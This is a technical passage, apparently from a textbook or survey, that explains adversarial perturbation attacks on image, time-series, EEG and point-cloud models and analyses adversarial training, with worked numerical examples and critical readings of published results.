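A joint limit on the number of changed pixels and the size of each change, like the one in SAIF, treats all parts of the image alike. But a shift of 0.1 that is invisible in foliage can stand out in a clear sky. Croce and Hein therefore let the permitted change vary with the surrounding pixels.

For each colour value, they compute two standard deviations, one over the pixel and its left and right neighbours and one over the pixel and those above and below. They take the square root of the smaller one and call it σᵢⱼ, for pixel i and colour j. The attacker may then replace the value xᵢⱼ with

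(1 + λᵢ σᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ,  where −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ,

in at most k pixels. The constant κ sets the overall strength, and the new value must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a red value is 0.6 and the two standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.16. Then σ is √0.09 = 0.3, and with κ = 0.4, the value can change by up to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072.

In a uniform patch of sky, σ is zero, so the pixels cannot change. The same holds along a clean vertical edge, where colours differ from left to right but not from top to bottom. The rule takes the smaller of the two standard deviations because a stray pixel on a straight edge is easy to spot. Each pixel has one λ, so its three colour values rise or fall together, which mostly changes its brightness rather than its hue.

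PGD₀ can satisfy these limits with one extra operation. Before choosing which k pixels to keep, it moves each pixel to the nearest colour within that pixel's limits.

Croce and Hein illustrate the difference on one photograph. Changing 0.04% of its pixels without limiting the size of the changes leaves visible specks. An attack that limits both the number of changed pixels and the L∞ norm of the perturbation changes 2.7% of the pixels, and the changes are still visible. The locally scaled attack also changes 2.7%, but the changes are very hard to see even in an enlargement. Because the comparison relies on example images, it is more an illustration than a measurement of what viewers notice.

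Making the perturbations harder to see made the attacks less effective. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images, except for the first column, which covers the test set. Each accuracy under attack is for the strongest single attack that Croce and Hein tried under that perturbation limit.

| Model's training | No attack | 10 pixels, any colour | 100 pixels, locally scaled with κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
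| Ordinary | 88.4% | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| On attacks limited only by count | 82.3% | 46.0% | 34.6% |
| On locally scaled attacks | 76.2% | 5.6% | 62.8% |

The concealed attack fooled the ordinary model less often, even with ten times as many pixels. Training on attacks made under one kind of limit also gave poor protection against attacks made under the other, so a model trained only against inconspicuous changes can still be fooled almost every time by ten bright pixels.

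### Why small changes show up in a time series

A gradient-sign attack moves every reading up or down by ε. In a smooth series, neighbouring readings are almost equal, so moving them in opposite directions creates a jump. With ε = 0.1, the readings 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 might become 0.60, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.43. Steps of 0.01 become swings of about 0.2, which form the sawtooth that Dong and colleagues describe when drawn on a line plot. In a photograph, the same shifts are faint differences in brightness among thousands of pixels, many of which already differ from their neighbours.

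In a toy example in *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) changed one feature by 37.72% of its range in an ImageNet photograph and in a heartbeat recording. The altered pixel was hard to find, but the altered reading was an obvious spike, because one pixel is a tiny part of a photograph, while a short recording may have only about a hundred readings.

Lowering ε makes the sawtooth smaller without changing its shape. The L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms depend only on the absolute sizes of the changes, not on their order or sign. Raising all four readings in the example by 0.1 is therefore the same size as the sawtooth under every one of these norms, so no limit on them can allow the smooth change and forbid the jagged one.

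An attacker can add a penalty for differences between successive changes, Σ|δₜ − δₜ₊₁|, which is 0.6 for the zigzag and 0 for the uniform shift. The Smooth Gradient Method uses this penalty, but Dong's team and *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) both report that it lowers the attack's success rate.

Li's team also found that rapid fluctuations help an attacker. They modified Dong's attack to penalise the slow-moving part of the perturbation and tested it on InceptionTime, a convolutional network, across 128 data sets. The success rate was almost the same (73.8% compared with 73.6%), but the average L2 length of the successful perturbations fell from 1.06 to 0.74. The more jagged attack would therefore count as subtler under an L2 measure.

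Wang and colleagues conclude that the smallest perturbation isn't always the least noticeable, and propose comparing the altered series with whole classes. They take its distance from the centre of its original class and from the centre of the class the model assigns, and divide each distance by that class's average spread. Their measure is the first scaled distance divided by the second. If the distances are 3 and 8 and the spreads are 2 and 4, the result is (3/2) / (8/4) = 0.75. A value below 1 means that the series is still closer to its original class on this scale. If the value is above 1, the model's answer is less surprising and the attack has partly failed.

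Sokerin and colleagues make the attack avoid a trained detector. The detector is usually a network of the same type as the target, and it learns to separate original series from attacked ones. Its training starts with strong attacks and weakens them by 20% at a time until its accuracy is no longer above 90%. The attacker then climbs

L(x) − α log D(x),

where L is the target model's loss, D(x) is the detector's estimated probability that someone has altered the series, and α sets how much concealment counts. A second version combines the two terms as a harmonic mean, which needs no α.

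Efficiency and concealability, the two measures of success, are both based on the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Efficiency is 1 minus the target's F1 score, and concealability is 1 minus the detector's. The averages below cover six data sets and four types of network.

| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
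| Iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Smooth Gradient Method | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Iterative FGSM with detector, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| Iterative FGSM with detector, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |

The attack lost a modest amount of efficiency and nearly escaped detection, but only by the detector used to both guide and evaluate it. That detector had been trained only on attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, so a defender who retrained it on series from the concealed attack would probably catch more of them. Sokerin's team also reported each attack at the settings and iteration with the best combined score, which favours the attacker. The method worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that tries changes to randomly chosen readings.

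### Reading a curve of accuracy against budget

Finding the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the smallest successful L∞ changes for five images are 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09, where 0 marks an image that the model already gets wrong. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. It is 80% at ε = 0, 40% at 8/255, 20% at 0.05 and 0% from 0.09 onwards. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the curve. The median change, 0.03, is a shorter summary, but it doesn't show that one image needs a change three times as large.

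The left end of the curve is the clean accuracy. A steep drop means the attack starts to succeed on many images at nearly the same budget, so a slightly different ε would give a very different score. A real attack may miss the smallest successful change, so the true curve lies on or below the measured one. Carlini and colleagues say the curve should eventually reach 0%. If it levels off above zero at budgets large enough to erase the image, the attack is failing.

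When two models' accuracy curves cross, which model is more robust depends on the budget. Scionis and colleagues, who combine several smallest-perturbation attacks, found such a pair on CIFAR-10. At the usual L2 limit of 0.5, a model trained against L∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, and one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the area under the jointly trained model's curve was slightly greater.

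Across the L2 budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. That number probably exaggerates the practical problem, because at very small or very large budgets a tiny difference in accuracy can move a model several places. Under L∞, only one pair of models had accuracy curves that crossed beyond the usual limit. A single score is therefore a better guide to L∞ rankings than to L2 rankings, at least among these models.

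*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* shows that a robustness comparison made at one ε can fail at a slightly larger or smaller one. Of 22 papers on robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, it counts 12 with results for only one ε, which leaves readers unable to check whether the comparisons hold at other values.

A fixed budget still makes sense when a real constraint sets the limit, such as the tolerance of a sensor. The attacker can then spend all the available effort searching for an adversarial example within that budget and stop at the first success. Testing several budgets this way takes more work, since an attack such as PGD₀ needs a new run for each budget k.

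### Do norms measure the right thing?

Critics object that norms measure human perception poorly. The sawtooth is good evidence for this objection, and images provide more. If black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, are shifted sideways by one pixel, every colour value changes by 1, the largest change possible, yet a person sees the same stripes. A much smaller change to a patch of clear sky can be obvious.

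Carlini and colleagues accept most of this. They call norm limits "highly limited" and agree that robustness within them doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they argue that norm limits let researchers make precise claims that others can test, and that a model that fails under small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

The second part of that reply is sound when a realistic attacker could make the same small changes as well as others. It is weaker when the attacker has less freedom, such as someone who can put a sticker on a road sign but can't adjust individual pixels. Croce and Hein's locally scaled attacks are an intermediate case. Under their stricter limit, the attacks still succeeded against ordinary models 50–70% of the time, though less often than the usual attacks.

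## Choosing time steps, points and channels

Some attackers control a group of features. One who tampers with a thermometer can change all of its readings but none from the pressure gauge beside it. One who briefly breaks into the data link can change the readings of both instruments, but only for a few moments. A sticker on a road sign covers a block of neighbouring pixels. In such cases, the best group to attack may not contain the feature with the largest gradient.

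### Scoring a group

Suppose a model reads two sensors, A and B, at three time steps, and the input gradient has these absolute values:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Channel B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

If the attacker may change each reading in one group by up to ε, the predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients in that group. The single reading that raises the loss most is A's first, which adds 0.9ε. The best channel is B, which adds 1.5ε, compared with 1.1ε for A. The best time step is the first, which adds 1.4ε. An attacker who chose the channel containing the largest single gradient would pick A, and the predicted rise would be more than a quarter smaller than with B.

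Adding up absolute gradients is correct only under an L∞ limit on the change. Under an L2 limit, by the dual-norm formula, the attacker should compare the L2 lengths of the gradients, which are 0.91 for A and 0.87 for B, so A becomes the better channel. Under an L1 limit, only the largest absolute gradient in each channel counts, and A is again the better channel.

The sum also applies only if the attacker can raise some readings and lower others. An attacker who can only miscalibrate a sensor adds the same offset to all its readings, so positive and negative gradients cancel. If B's gradients are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, an offset of ε adds only 0.5ε to the loss, while the same offset to A adds 1.1ε if A's gradients are all positive.

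Sensors often measure in different units, so the attacker has to multiply each gradient by the permitted change before comparing channels. A gradient of 0.2 per degree with a limit of 0.5 °C gives 0.1. A gradient of 0.0001 per pascal with a limit of 2,000 pascals gives 0.2, although the raw gradient is 2,000 times smaller.

After choosing a group, the attacker sets the gradient outside it to zero and runs projected gradient descent (PGD) as usual. This is easier than an ordinary sparse attack, where PGD has trouble with the L0 limit. If there are few groups, the attacker can skip the ranking, attack every group and keep the best result. This is practical for pairs of channels in a seven-channel series, which has only 21 of them. It also finds pairs whose effect does not show in the gradient at the starting point because of interactions or saturation.

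In a colour image, the usual group is the pixel, and a limit of k pixels allows up to 3k changed colour values. One pixel might have gradients of 0.6, 0 and 0 for its three colours, and another 0.3 for each. The first pixel ranks higher if colour values are ranked individually, but the second ranks higher if each pixel's gradients are summed, because its total is 0.9. Sticker positions can be ranked the same way, by summing the gradients over the pixels the sticker would cover. A square sticker of 20 by 20 pixels fits into a 224 by 224 image in 42,025 positions, and one gradient computation gives a first-order score for all of them.

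### Time steps near the forecast

A forecasting model predicts the next readings in a series from past ones. It doesn't output a class label, so an attacker tries either to increase the forecast error or to pull the forecast towards a chosen curve. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six time-series foundation models, which are trained on series from many fields so that they can forecast a new series without further training. The eight data sets included electricity use, road traffic, weather and births. In the main tests, each model received 128 past readings.

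The attacker doesn't know the future values, so they use the model's original forecast as the reference and try to move the new forecast away from it. At the unmodified input, the forecast equals the reference, so the squared error is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. An attacker who uses this loss therefore has to start from a slightly perturbed series to get a ranking.

Zhang and colleagues limit both the share of time steps that the attack may change, r, and the size of each change. They set the size limit to ε times the variance of the input series, to give series on different scales comparable limits. But variance has squared units, so the attack's strength depends on the unit of measurement. If a temperature series has a standard deviation of 2 °C, its variance is 4, and ε = 0.5 lets each reading move by 2 °C, or one standard deviation. In Fahrenheit, the same series has a standard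 deviation of 3.6 and a variance of 12.96, so each reading can move by 6.48 °F, or 1.8 standard deviations. Comparisons between models on one data set are unaffected, because every model faces the same limit, but comparisons between data sets partly reflect the units. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation would have avoided the problem.

To find the most sensitive time steps, the team computed the size of the gradient at each step, recorded the 25 steps with the largest gradients for each input, and counted how often each position appeared. These positions clustered near the forecast boundary, at the most recent readings. Moirai, one of the six models, also had sensitive positions that recurred across data sets, possibly because it reads a series in patches of consecutive readings.

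This pattern is plausible, since recent readings are usually the most useful for forecasting. It also suits a live attacker, who can alter new readings but not past ones. But the counts don't measure how much more the recent steps matter, or how far the forecast moves when an attack changes them. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues changed the last steps of every series instead of ranking each series' steps separately. With r = 0.25, the attack could alter the final 32 of 128 readings.

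They compared PGD, run for 300 steps, with the black-box attack SimBA. SimBA moves the series slightly in a random direction and keeps the change if it improves the attack's objective. Otherwise, it tries the opposite direction. The table shows the increase in forecast error divided by the original error, so 1 means the error doubled. Each range covers the eight data sets, with each data set's result averaged over 16 combinations of r and ε.

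| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

PGD was far stronger against TimesFM, raising its error to as much as 50 times the original, but SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE on all eight data sets. TimeMoE sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this switching disrupts the gradient. If so, TimeMoE's low PGD scores are a case of gradient masking. A map of its most sensitive time steps may then be unreliable too, because it comes from the same gradients. Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no PGD results because they sort readings into discrete bins, which gradients can't pass through.

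The paper says that "even minimal perturbations" can change forecasts significantly, but these averages are weak evidence for that because they include attacks that change every reading by up to the full variance. For a series with a variance of 1, that is one standard deviation.

SimBA's results also depended on the directions in which it perturbed the series. Wavelets, which shift a run of neighbouring readings together, worked best. Directions that changed a single reading came second, and smooth waves across the whole series came last. At least for these models, an attacker with a limited number of queries does better by moving suitable groups of readings together.

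Longer inputs gave better forecasts on clean data but made attacks more damaging. With r = 0.5, PGD produced more than seven times as much error when the input grew from 128 readings to 512. Part of this increase comes from the larger budget, which rose from 64 changed readings to 256. A test with the same number of changed readings would show whether the longer input itself makes a model more fragile. Larger models were usually more vulnerable to PGD, although the 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM did worse than the 500-million-parameter one. The damage from SimBA showed no clear pattern with model size.

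The team also tried to steer forecasts towards chosen curves. A score of 1 means the attack closed the whole gap between the original forecast and the target, and 0 means it made no progress. Against TimesFM, PGD scored 0.58 when the target was the forecast turned upside down and up to 0.80 when the target was a steady drift. It scored only 0.27 to 0.29 when the target changed just the first or last quarter of the forecast. For UniTS, the scores for those two local targets were about −6, meaning the forecast ended up much further from the target than it began. An attacker can always score 0 by changing nothing, so the negative scores reflect a badly tuned attack and are poor evidence that UniTS resists this steering.

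### Ranking by masking

An attacker can also measure the importance of a time step by masking it and seeing how the forecast changes. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier attack, AAIM, that works this way. AAIM first uses the gradient's sign to compute a change for every time step, then scores the steps by masking and keeps the changes only at the most important ones.

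Masking measures the effect of a real change instead of a slope, so saturation is less likely to distort the result. It needs about one forward pass per time step, or 96 for an input of 96 readings, whereas one backward pass gives the gradient at every step. But removing a reading is a different change from moving it by ε. A model might handle a missing reading well but do badly on one that is 10% too high, or the reverse.

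### One reading in many forecasts

A forecasting system usually makes a new prediction whenever a reading arrives, so its inputs overlap. If each input contains 96 readings, the same reading appears in up to 96 inputs. An attack that treats every input separately may raise that reading in one input and lower it in the next, but a sensor's log holds only one value for each moment. A realistic attack must therefore treat all copies of a reading as one group and change them by the same amount.

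Because the change is shared, the attacker has to add the gradients with their signs. Suppose a reading appears in three inputs, with gradients of 0.8, −0.3 and −0.3. Separate attacks could raise it in the first input and lower it in the other two, for a total gain of 1.4ε. The best shared change raises it in all three, for a gain of 0.8ε − 0.3ε − 0.3ε = 0.2ε.

Su and colleagues' attack, MI-TGAM, repeats this calculation ten times. Each round computes the gradient for every input, adds up the gradients for the same reading, combines the total with those from earlier rounds, and moves the reading in the direction of the result's sign. Each reading may change by at most 10% of its own value. This limit avoids the variance rule's squared units but depends on where the scale puts zero. A temperature of 0 °C can't change at all, while the same temperature written as 32 °F can change by 3.2 °F.

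The table shows how much three attacks increased the mean squared error of TimesNet, a convolutional forecasting model, on road-traffic data. The ordinary attacks were turned into shared ones by picking one of the conflicting changes at random for each reading.

| Attack | Separate change in each input | One shared change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| MI-TGAM | – | 15.5% |

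Most of the damage from the ordinary attacks depended on giving the same reading several values at once, so tests that attack each input separately can greatly overstate what someone could do by editing a single record. MI-TGAM recovered part of the lost damage. Across four models, it raised squared error more than the strongest rival under the shared constraint on all three data sets. The average increases were 10.9% against 6.4% on transformer data, 25.7% against 8.4% on electricity use, and 9.5% against 3.1% on traffic.

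The random choice makes the rival methods look weaker than necessary, since taking the direction that most inputs favour would be just as simple. Still, the summing itself seems to account for most of MI-TGAM's effect. When the team varied the number of rounds on the transformer data, MI-TGAM came close to its best result after only one round.

MI-TGAM requires the attacker to know values far into the future. It adds up the gradients for a reading across every input that contains it, including later ones, and the loss compares each forecast with the true outcome. With inputs and forecasts of 96 steps each, the attacker needs values up to 191 steps ahead, which is almost eight days for hourly data. An attacker who rewrites a stored record has these values, but one who tampers with a live sensor would have to predict them, which would probably make the attack weaker.

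### Few sensors and few electrodes

MI-TGAM changes every variable of a series at every time step, which requires control of all the sensors. The attacker sums the absolute gradients over time within each channel, as in the grid, to find the best few to perturb.

The loss should cover only the output the attacker wants to damage. Suppose a utility forecasts demand in ten districts with one model, and the attacker wants to spoil the first district's forecast without touching its meter. The attacker computes the gradient of that district's forecast error, ignores the entries for its own readings, and uses the rest to rank the other nine districts. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2023) studies this indirect attack, in which changes to a few other series shift a target series' forecast, so checking the target's own meter would not reveal the attack.

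An indirect attack works only on a model that combines channels. Some forecasting models apply the same network to each series separately, so the gradient of one district's forecast with respect to another district's readings is zero. These models are truly immune to the indirect attack, because no change to the other districts' readings can affect the forecast.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a similar grid, with electrodes on the scalp as channels. EEG spellers let people choose letters without moving, and other EEG classifiers recognise imagined movements or signs of illness. One second of recording from 32 electrodes, sampled 256 times a second, contains 8,192 features. An attacker needs access to the amplifier or the software to change all of them, but can change 256 by interfering with one electrode.

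Preprocessing can spread a change from one electrode to the rest. Many EEG systems subtract the average of all electrodes from each one to remove disturbances common to the whole head. With 32 electrodes, raising one by 1 microvolt then raises that channel by 31/32 of a microvolt and lowers each of the others by 1/32. The attacker therefore needs the gradient with respect to the raw recording. At each moment, an electrode's raw gradient equals its gradient after preprocessing minus the average of those gradients over all electrodes. If every electrode has the same gradient after preprocessing, the raw gradients are zero, and changing a single electrode has no first-order effect, even if the gradients after preprocessing are large.

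### Deleting points from a 3D scan

A laser scanner records an object as a point cloud, an unordered list of points with three coordinates each. The natural group is a single point's three coordinates. An attacker can move a point or delete it, but a gradient can't measure deletion directly, because no small change to the coordinates makes a point partly disappear.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, get around this by sliding the point towards the centre of the object. Their argument is that the outer points carry the shape, while a point at the centre tells the model almost nothing, so moving a point there is much like deleting it. They define the centre c by the median of each coordinate. If r is the distance of a point x from the centre, the chain rule gives the slope of the loss along the line from the centre through the point:

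∂L/∂r = Σⱼ (∂L/∂xⱼ) · (xⱼ − cⱼ)/r.

A negative slope means that the loss rises as the point moves inwards. The saliency score is

s = −(∂L/∂r) · r^(1+α),

and the team sets α to 1, so the score is the inward slope times r². A first-order estimate of the effect of moving a point all the way to the centre would be the inward slope times r, which is the case α = 0. The extra factor of r comes from rescaling the distance, and it favours points far from the centre.

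To check that sliding points to the centre resembles deleting them, the team produced thousands of pairs of point clouds. In each pair, they deleted 100 of 1,024 points from one cloud and moved the same points to the centre in the other. PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, gave both versions the same label in more than 95% of pairs. This supports the approximation, but it is weaker evidence for randomly chosen points, because deleting them hardly changes PointNet's answers.

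The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, rescores the remaining points and repeats. The paper's printed algorithm swaps "highest" and "lowest", so an implementation should follow the paper's text instead. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, with up to 200 of 1,024 points deleted.

| Model | Random points deleted | 200 highest scores deleted | Lowest scores deleted, best result |
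|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

The saliency scores identified important points better than a rule based on PointNet's own structure. PointNet computes a list of numbers for each point, then keeps only the largest value at each position in the list across all points. The rule ranks points by how many of these maxima they supply. Deleting the top-ranked points reduced PointNet's accuracy to 58.1%, while deleting points chosen by the saliency scores reduced it to 44.3%. PointNet++ and DGCNN, which also use the relations between neighbouring points, were more robust than PointNet.

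The paper's best-known picture shows a bench that a model misclassifies after only 5% of its points are removed, but the measured results involve removing nearly 20%. Zheng and colleagues say that the altered bench can trick people too, and that people recognise several of the other altered objects as something else. A lamp without its base may no longer count as a lamp, so some of these successes may not be adversarial examples in the strict sense.

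In the last column, deleting the points with the lowest scores raised accuracy, which shows that some points push the model away from the right answer. Users can't yet find and remove such points in a new scan this way, because each score comes from a loss that depends on the true label, which they don't have.

### Moving a point is a different question

The deletion score uses only the part of the gradient that points towards or away from the centre. An attacker who moves a point can use all of it. Suppose that three points all lie at a distance of 1 from the centre, along the first axis:

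| Gradient at the point | Deletion score | Rise in loss from the best move of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| (2, 0, 0) | −2 | 0.20 |

For an attacker, the first point is the best one to delete but the worst one to move. Moving the second point sideways raises the loss four times as much as moving the first, even though its deletion score is zero. Deleting the third point would lower the loss, but pushing it outwards raises the loss.

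*Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduces a score for attacks that slide points along the object's surface, which keeps the shape intact. The score is the length of the gradient at each point after removing the part perpendicular to the surface, whose direction is estimated from the point's nearest neighbours. On a sphere, this score and the deletion score use separate parts of the gradient, because the deletion score uses movement towards the centre, which is perpendicular to the surface. On other shapes, the two scores partly overlap.

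Moving the 30% of points with the highest surface scores reduced accuracy by more than 40% on different models. The ranking seems to depend on the object as well as on the model. When four networks were compared in pairs, an average of 75.8% of the top-ranked points were the same, whereas random selections would share 30%.

Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, also object to earlier ways of choosing points, because counting the maxima that a point supplies ignores what the later layers do with them, and raw gradients can miss a point's influence when the model's response has saturated. They use integrated gradients instead, which average the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, so they detect a response that is steep early on the path and flat at its end. Their one-point attack selects the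 point with the highest score, sets the gradient for all the others to zero and moves the selected point until the label changes.

The attack fooled PointNet on 98.7% of the objects that the model had classified correctly. In the same comparison, choosing points with Zheng's saliency map succeeded on 56.0% to 58.4% and changed 358 to 424 points. Choosing points at random did about as well, succeeding on 55.6% and changing 413 points.

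These figures don't show which score is better. The comparison takes some of its results from another paper, and lists Zheng's map among methods for moving points, although Zheng's team designed and tested it for deleting them. The attacks also differed greatly in how far they could move points. The Hausdorff distance, which here measures how far the most isolated point of one cloud lies from the other cloud, was 0.0025 for the saliency-map attacks and 0.845 for the one-point attack, about 340 times as much. Each object fits in a box that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis. Against PointNet++, the one-point attack succeeded on 99.1% of objects, but the distance was 16.1, so the moved point was far outside the object. A fair test would keep the permitted distance and the search method the same and change only the rule for choosing points.

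When points can't be moved as far, changing only a few of them is much less effective. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack to point clouds. For each of a point's three coordinates, they multiplied the size of its effect on the true label by the size of its effect on the other labels, then added the three products to get the point's score. In each of ten rounds, they moved the point with the highest score by 0.5 along each axis. On ModelNet40, this fooled PointNet on 56.4% of objects but PointNet++ on only 9.8%. An attack that moved all the points along the gradient fooled them on 90.1% and 96.4%, respectively.

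A point far from its neighbours is also easy to detect. On a set of 16 easily distinguished classes, the saliency attack made PointNet misclassify 40.9% of objects. When Liu and colleagues removed points unusually far from their ten nearest neighbours before classification, the error rate fell to 0.5%. The filter caused errors on 2.6% of unmodified objects, and the attack was not designed to evade it.

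## Training a model on attack-generated data

Developers can use the same attacks to generate training data. The simplest approach is to attack a trained model once, give the altered inputs their correct labels, add them to the training set and train again. Another is to generate new adversarial examples against the current weights at every training step, which is what researchers usually mean by adversarial training. A developer can also penalise large input gradients instead of generating examples.

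### Why a fixed set goes out of date

An adversarial example exploits the weights of one model, and retraining changes those weights. Suppose a linear model with no constant has weights (3, −1). The input (0.3, 0.2) has the true label +1, and the model classifies it correctly with a score of 0.7. Under an L∞ limit of 0.2, the worst change lowers the first feature and raises the second. The result, (0.1, 0.4), scores −0.1, so the model misclassifies it. The developer labels this example +1, adds it to the training set and retrains the model.

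A new model with weights (−1, 3) would classify both the original input and the stored example correctly, with scores of 0.3 and 1.1. But its absolute weights still add up to 4, so an attacker can lower any score by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the model is no harder to fool. For example, raising the first feature of the original input and lowering the second changes its score from 0.3 to −0.5.

A fixed set of adversarial examples takes little computation, and a developer can keep it to check that a known failure hasn't come back. Once the model has trained on that set, though, high accuracy on it is poor evidence of robustness.

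### The min-max objective

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem for each of the N training inputs, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use ten steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10, within an L∞ limit of 8/255. One training step then goes as follows:

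1. Take a batch of images with their labels, and add a perturbation within the limit to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps on each image.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the loss against the true labels and backpropagate to the weights.
4. Update the weights and discard the altered images.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. This still gives the correct derivative if the attack has found a unique maximum, because a tiny adjustment to δ would not raise the loss to first order. A real attack only gets near the maximum, so the derivative is approximate.

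In the two-feature example, the model with weights (3, −1) gives the altered input (0.1, 0.4) a score of −0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −0.525 × (0.1, 0.4), so a step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to about (3.05, −0.79). The sum of their absolute values falls from 4 to 3.84, so an attack of the same size can change the score less, and the input's worst-case score rises from −0.10 to −0.01. A step on the unaltered input would have increased the sum to 4.03 and raised the worst-case score only to −0.06.

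Many current recipes use a loss called TRADES, which adds the loss on the clean image to β times a measure of how much the attack's perturbation changes the model's output. A larger β usually raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy, but not at a fixed rate. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 for one CIFAR-10 transformer. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

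### Penalising the gradient instead

For small ε, the inner maximum has a simple formula. As shown earlier, the best small perturbation under an L∞ limit raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. So, to first order,

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁.

Minimising the right-hand side amounts to training with a gradient penalty. To first order, this is the same as training on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), because FGSM takes the step that produces the second term. An L2 limit on the perturbation gives a penalty on the L2 length of the gradient, and an L1 limit gives a penalty on the gradient's largest absolute entry. Training with the penalty requires backpropagating through the first backward pass to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights, but it doesn't require a repeated attack.

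The formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. For example, a logistic regression model might have absolute weights that add up to 10, and an input might have a score of 2 in favor of the correct class and a clean loss of 0.13. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.25, but the true value is 0.31. At ε = 0.4, it gives 0.60, but the true value is 2.13.

The error is far larger for confident models. Multiplying that model's weights and constant by 10 leaves every predicted label unchanged. At ε = 0.4, however, the penalised loss falls below 10⁻⁷ because the gradient has almost vanished, while the true worst-case loss rises to 20. Minimising the penalty can therefore produce masked gradients instead of robustness. Training on a weak attack has a similar problem, but training on the true worst case does not.

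### What the extra passes cost

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per training iteration on CIFAR-10. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, as does the weight update, so an iteration needs eight of each, compared with one of each in ordinary training.

The computation rises by somewhat less than eight times, because an attack step doesn't need the derivatives for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts an iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary one. A rough count gives a similar figure. If the forward pass, the derivatives passed back between layers and the derivatives for the weights each take one unit of work, an ordinary iteration takes 3 units. Ten attack steps take 20, and a TRADES update on both the clean and the altered images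 takes 6, for a total of 26, or 8.7 times as much.

Sparse attacks need more steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) report in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that twenty-step training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, took about 325 hours on one graphics processor.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on a one-step attack reduces computation because each weight update needs two forward and two backward passes. This often works for a while and then fails abruptly. Within a few updates, the model becomes almost perfectly accurate against the one-step attack, and its accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

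The curved loss used earlier to explain PGD shows how both can be true. A single step of 0.4 leaves that loss unchanged, so a one-step attack of that size would fail, but a step half as long raises it by 0.2. Training only on full-size steps lowers the loss at the end of the step, and this can happen by making the loss curve between the start and the end.

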